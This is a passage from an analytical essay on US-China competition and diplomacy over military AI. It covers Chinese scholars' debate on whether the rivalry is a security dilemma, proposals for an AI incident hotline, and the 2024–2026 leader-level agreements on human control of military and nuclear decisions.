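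The PLA's specialists are more specific. RAND's review of their writing found that the PLA intends to use AI to improve its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, for example by combining information from different domains of warfare. Morris and Gao (2025), in *PLA Watch*, describe armed four-legged robots and a live-fire demonstration of drones by the arms maker Norinco. A manufacturer's demonstration mostly shows what it hopes to sell, and provides little evidence of how well Chinese units could use such weapons against an enemy jamming their communications.

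The American and Israeli campaign against Iran is the best example of one army's use of AI prompting the other to want more. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, described AI-driven warfare as at a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster. China's defence ministry, however, urged caution when it addressed American use of AI. In March, after reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, a ministry spokesman said that humans must keep control of all AI weapons, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since an army can adopt AI quickly and still keep humans in control.

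### Is it a security dilemma?

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, thinks the rivalry has many features of a security dilemma. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) takes four elements from Herz: the lack of any authority above states, uncertainty about what others intend, competitive measures for self-protection, and less security for everyone as a result. Xiao notes that no binding treaty governs AI. Americans saw China's industrial plans and growing power as a challenge to their leadership and responded with export controls and restrictions on Chinese firms, which Chinese saw as an attempt to hold their country back.

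Xiao supports the first two elements well, but they are true of almost any pair of rivals. For the others, Xiao relies heavily on the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, the spread of protectionism, and reports that people in many countries feel insecure. People could feel insecure even if neither country had any military AI. Like Li in 2019, Xiao describes American restrictions in some detail but names no Chinese military programme.

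Xiao's list also leaves out what each state wants. In the classic security dilemma, both states want only to be safe. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, calls the predicament of China and the United States "not simply" a security dilemma, since "neither side is motivated merely by a desire to preserve the status quo". Each hopes to use AI to change the balance in its own favour, which Qi thinks makes the likely damage greater.

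CISS published essays by Xiao and Qi in the same collection in June 2026, and the two are not from opposing camps. Qi accepts much of the usual account, including that each country invests more because it fears falling behind. Qi offers little evidence about either government's motives, which are hard to infer from behaviour. A state that wants only safety may still seek a lead to protect itself against a rival whose plans it can't see.

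One way to tell the two motives apart is to see whether a state eases off when its rival makes a concession. The January loosening of restrictions on chip sales was a very weak test of this. By Bessent's account China bought little, which could be because Beijing was determined to get ahead or because Chinese buyers doubted that American policy would last, as the previous year's record gave them reason to.

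Xiao calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Trust could be enough in the earlier stag hunt, but Qi's description is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. If Qi is right, the two governments need agreements that each could verify or would keep out of self-interest.

Agreements to prevent accidents are the easiest of this kind to reach, because neither government gains from a war that starts with a software fault. Qi proposes a narrow hotline that officials would use when something went wrong with an AI system, to work out whether the problem was real, whether it was spreading and whether someone had faked it. They would discuss blame later. Each side would send a short, standard set of facts, such as when the incident happened, what it affected and what that side was doing to contain it.

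A government seeking an advantage could still lie over such a hotline, or use it to learn how quickly the other side notices an attack. Limiting the exchange to a short list of facts reduces what each side reveals, but can't stop either from lying. The hotline would still be worth having for real accidents, when each government wants the other to believe the truth.

Limits on useful weapons would be much harder to achieve. Qi worries that AI could help the stronger side find the other's nuclear forces, which would tempt it to strike first. Expecting this, the weaker side might launch its missiles before it lost them. A promise that humans will decide when to launch would not stop either country from using AI to find the other's missiles. If both want that ability, neither will give it up without a way to check that the other has too.

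### From expert talks to an incident channel

Chinese and American experts began talking about AI well before their governments did. In October 2019, a few months after Zhu and Long's article came out, CISS and the Brookings Institution started a Track II dialogue on AI and international security. By June 2026 it had met 14 times and led to research reports from each side and three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The terminology work matters because two governments can't agree to limit autonomous weapons if they mean different things by "autonomous".

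Qi writes that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact", but doesn't name a policy they changed. The evidence for Zhu and Long's influence is even weaker. Only the timing connects their article to the CISS-Brookings dialogue, and there is no sign that it affected any of the official steps that followed.

The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where they discussed risks and global governance. The meeting ended without a joint agreement, and two years later Xiao and colleagues wrote about the "resumption" of the dialogue. Sun's claim in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) that the meeting made AI a standing item in their official talks therefore seems overstated.

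That November Joe Biden and Xi went further and agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later called this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security, writing on China-US Focus. The statement is narrower than the ban on AI in nuclear control systems that Li proposed in 2019, and it does not provide for verification. Sun considers a complete ban unrealistic. If that is right, the two governments would still have to decide which uses of AI in nuclear command are acceptable.

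After Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would continue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI. Sun takes this as a sign that Washington wants to keep talking whichever party is in power, but mentions no project or meeting that resulted. Xiao and colleagues report that the two leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental AI dialogue. Technology got little public attention at that summit. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither government's summary explicitly mentioned the competition over technology.

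The two countries first held the new dialogue in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Within days, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to meet again in November, set up a channel for AI incidents, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

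The incident channel is the closest the two governments have come to Qi's hotline. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The name of the technology was also unsettled, since the White House said the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence" while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called it artificial intelligence.

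The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks. Bessent worked on the incident channel before the September summit, and BIS says his department and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule. Officials who handle both subjects can offer concessions on chips in return for progress on safety, but a dispute over chips could also halt the safety talks.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent, in a speech, still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up. It is unclear whether the round of talks due that month took place. Trump and Xi were friendly when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November but left their disputes over chips unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They also disagreed on international rules, judging by the headline of Euronews'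 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His descriptions of the agreement vary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

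The first promise would rule out a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. The second would let a general approve an attack and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, so it would allow most of what either army might want to build. Unless the two governments settle on one wording, neither will be able to show that the other has broken the agreement.
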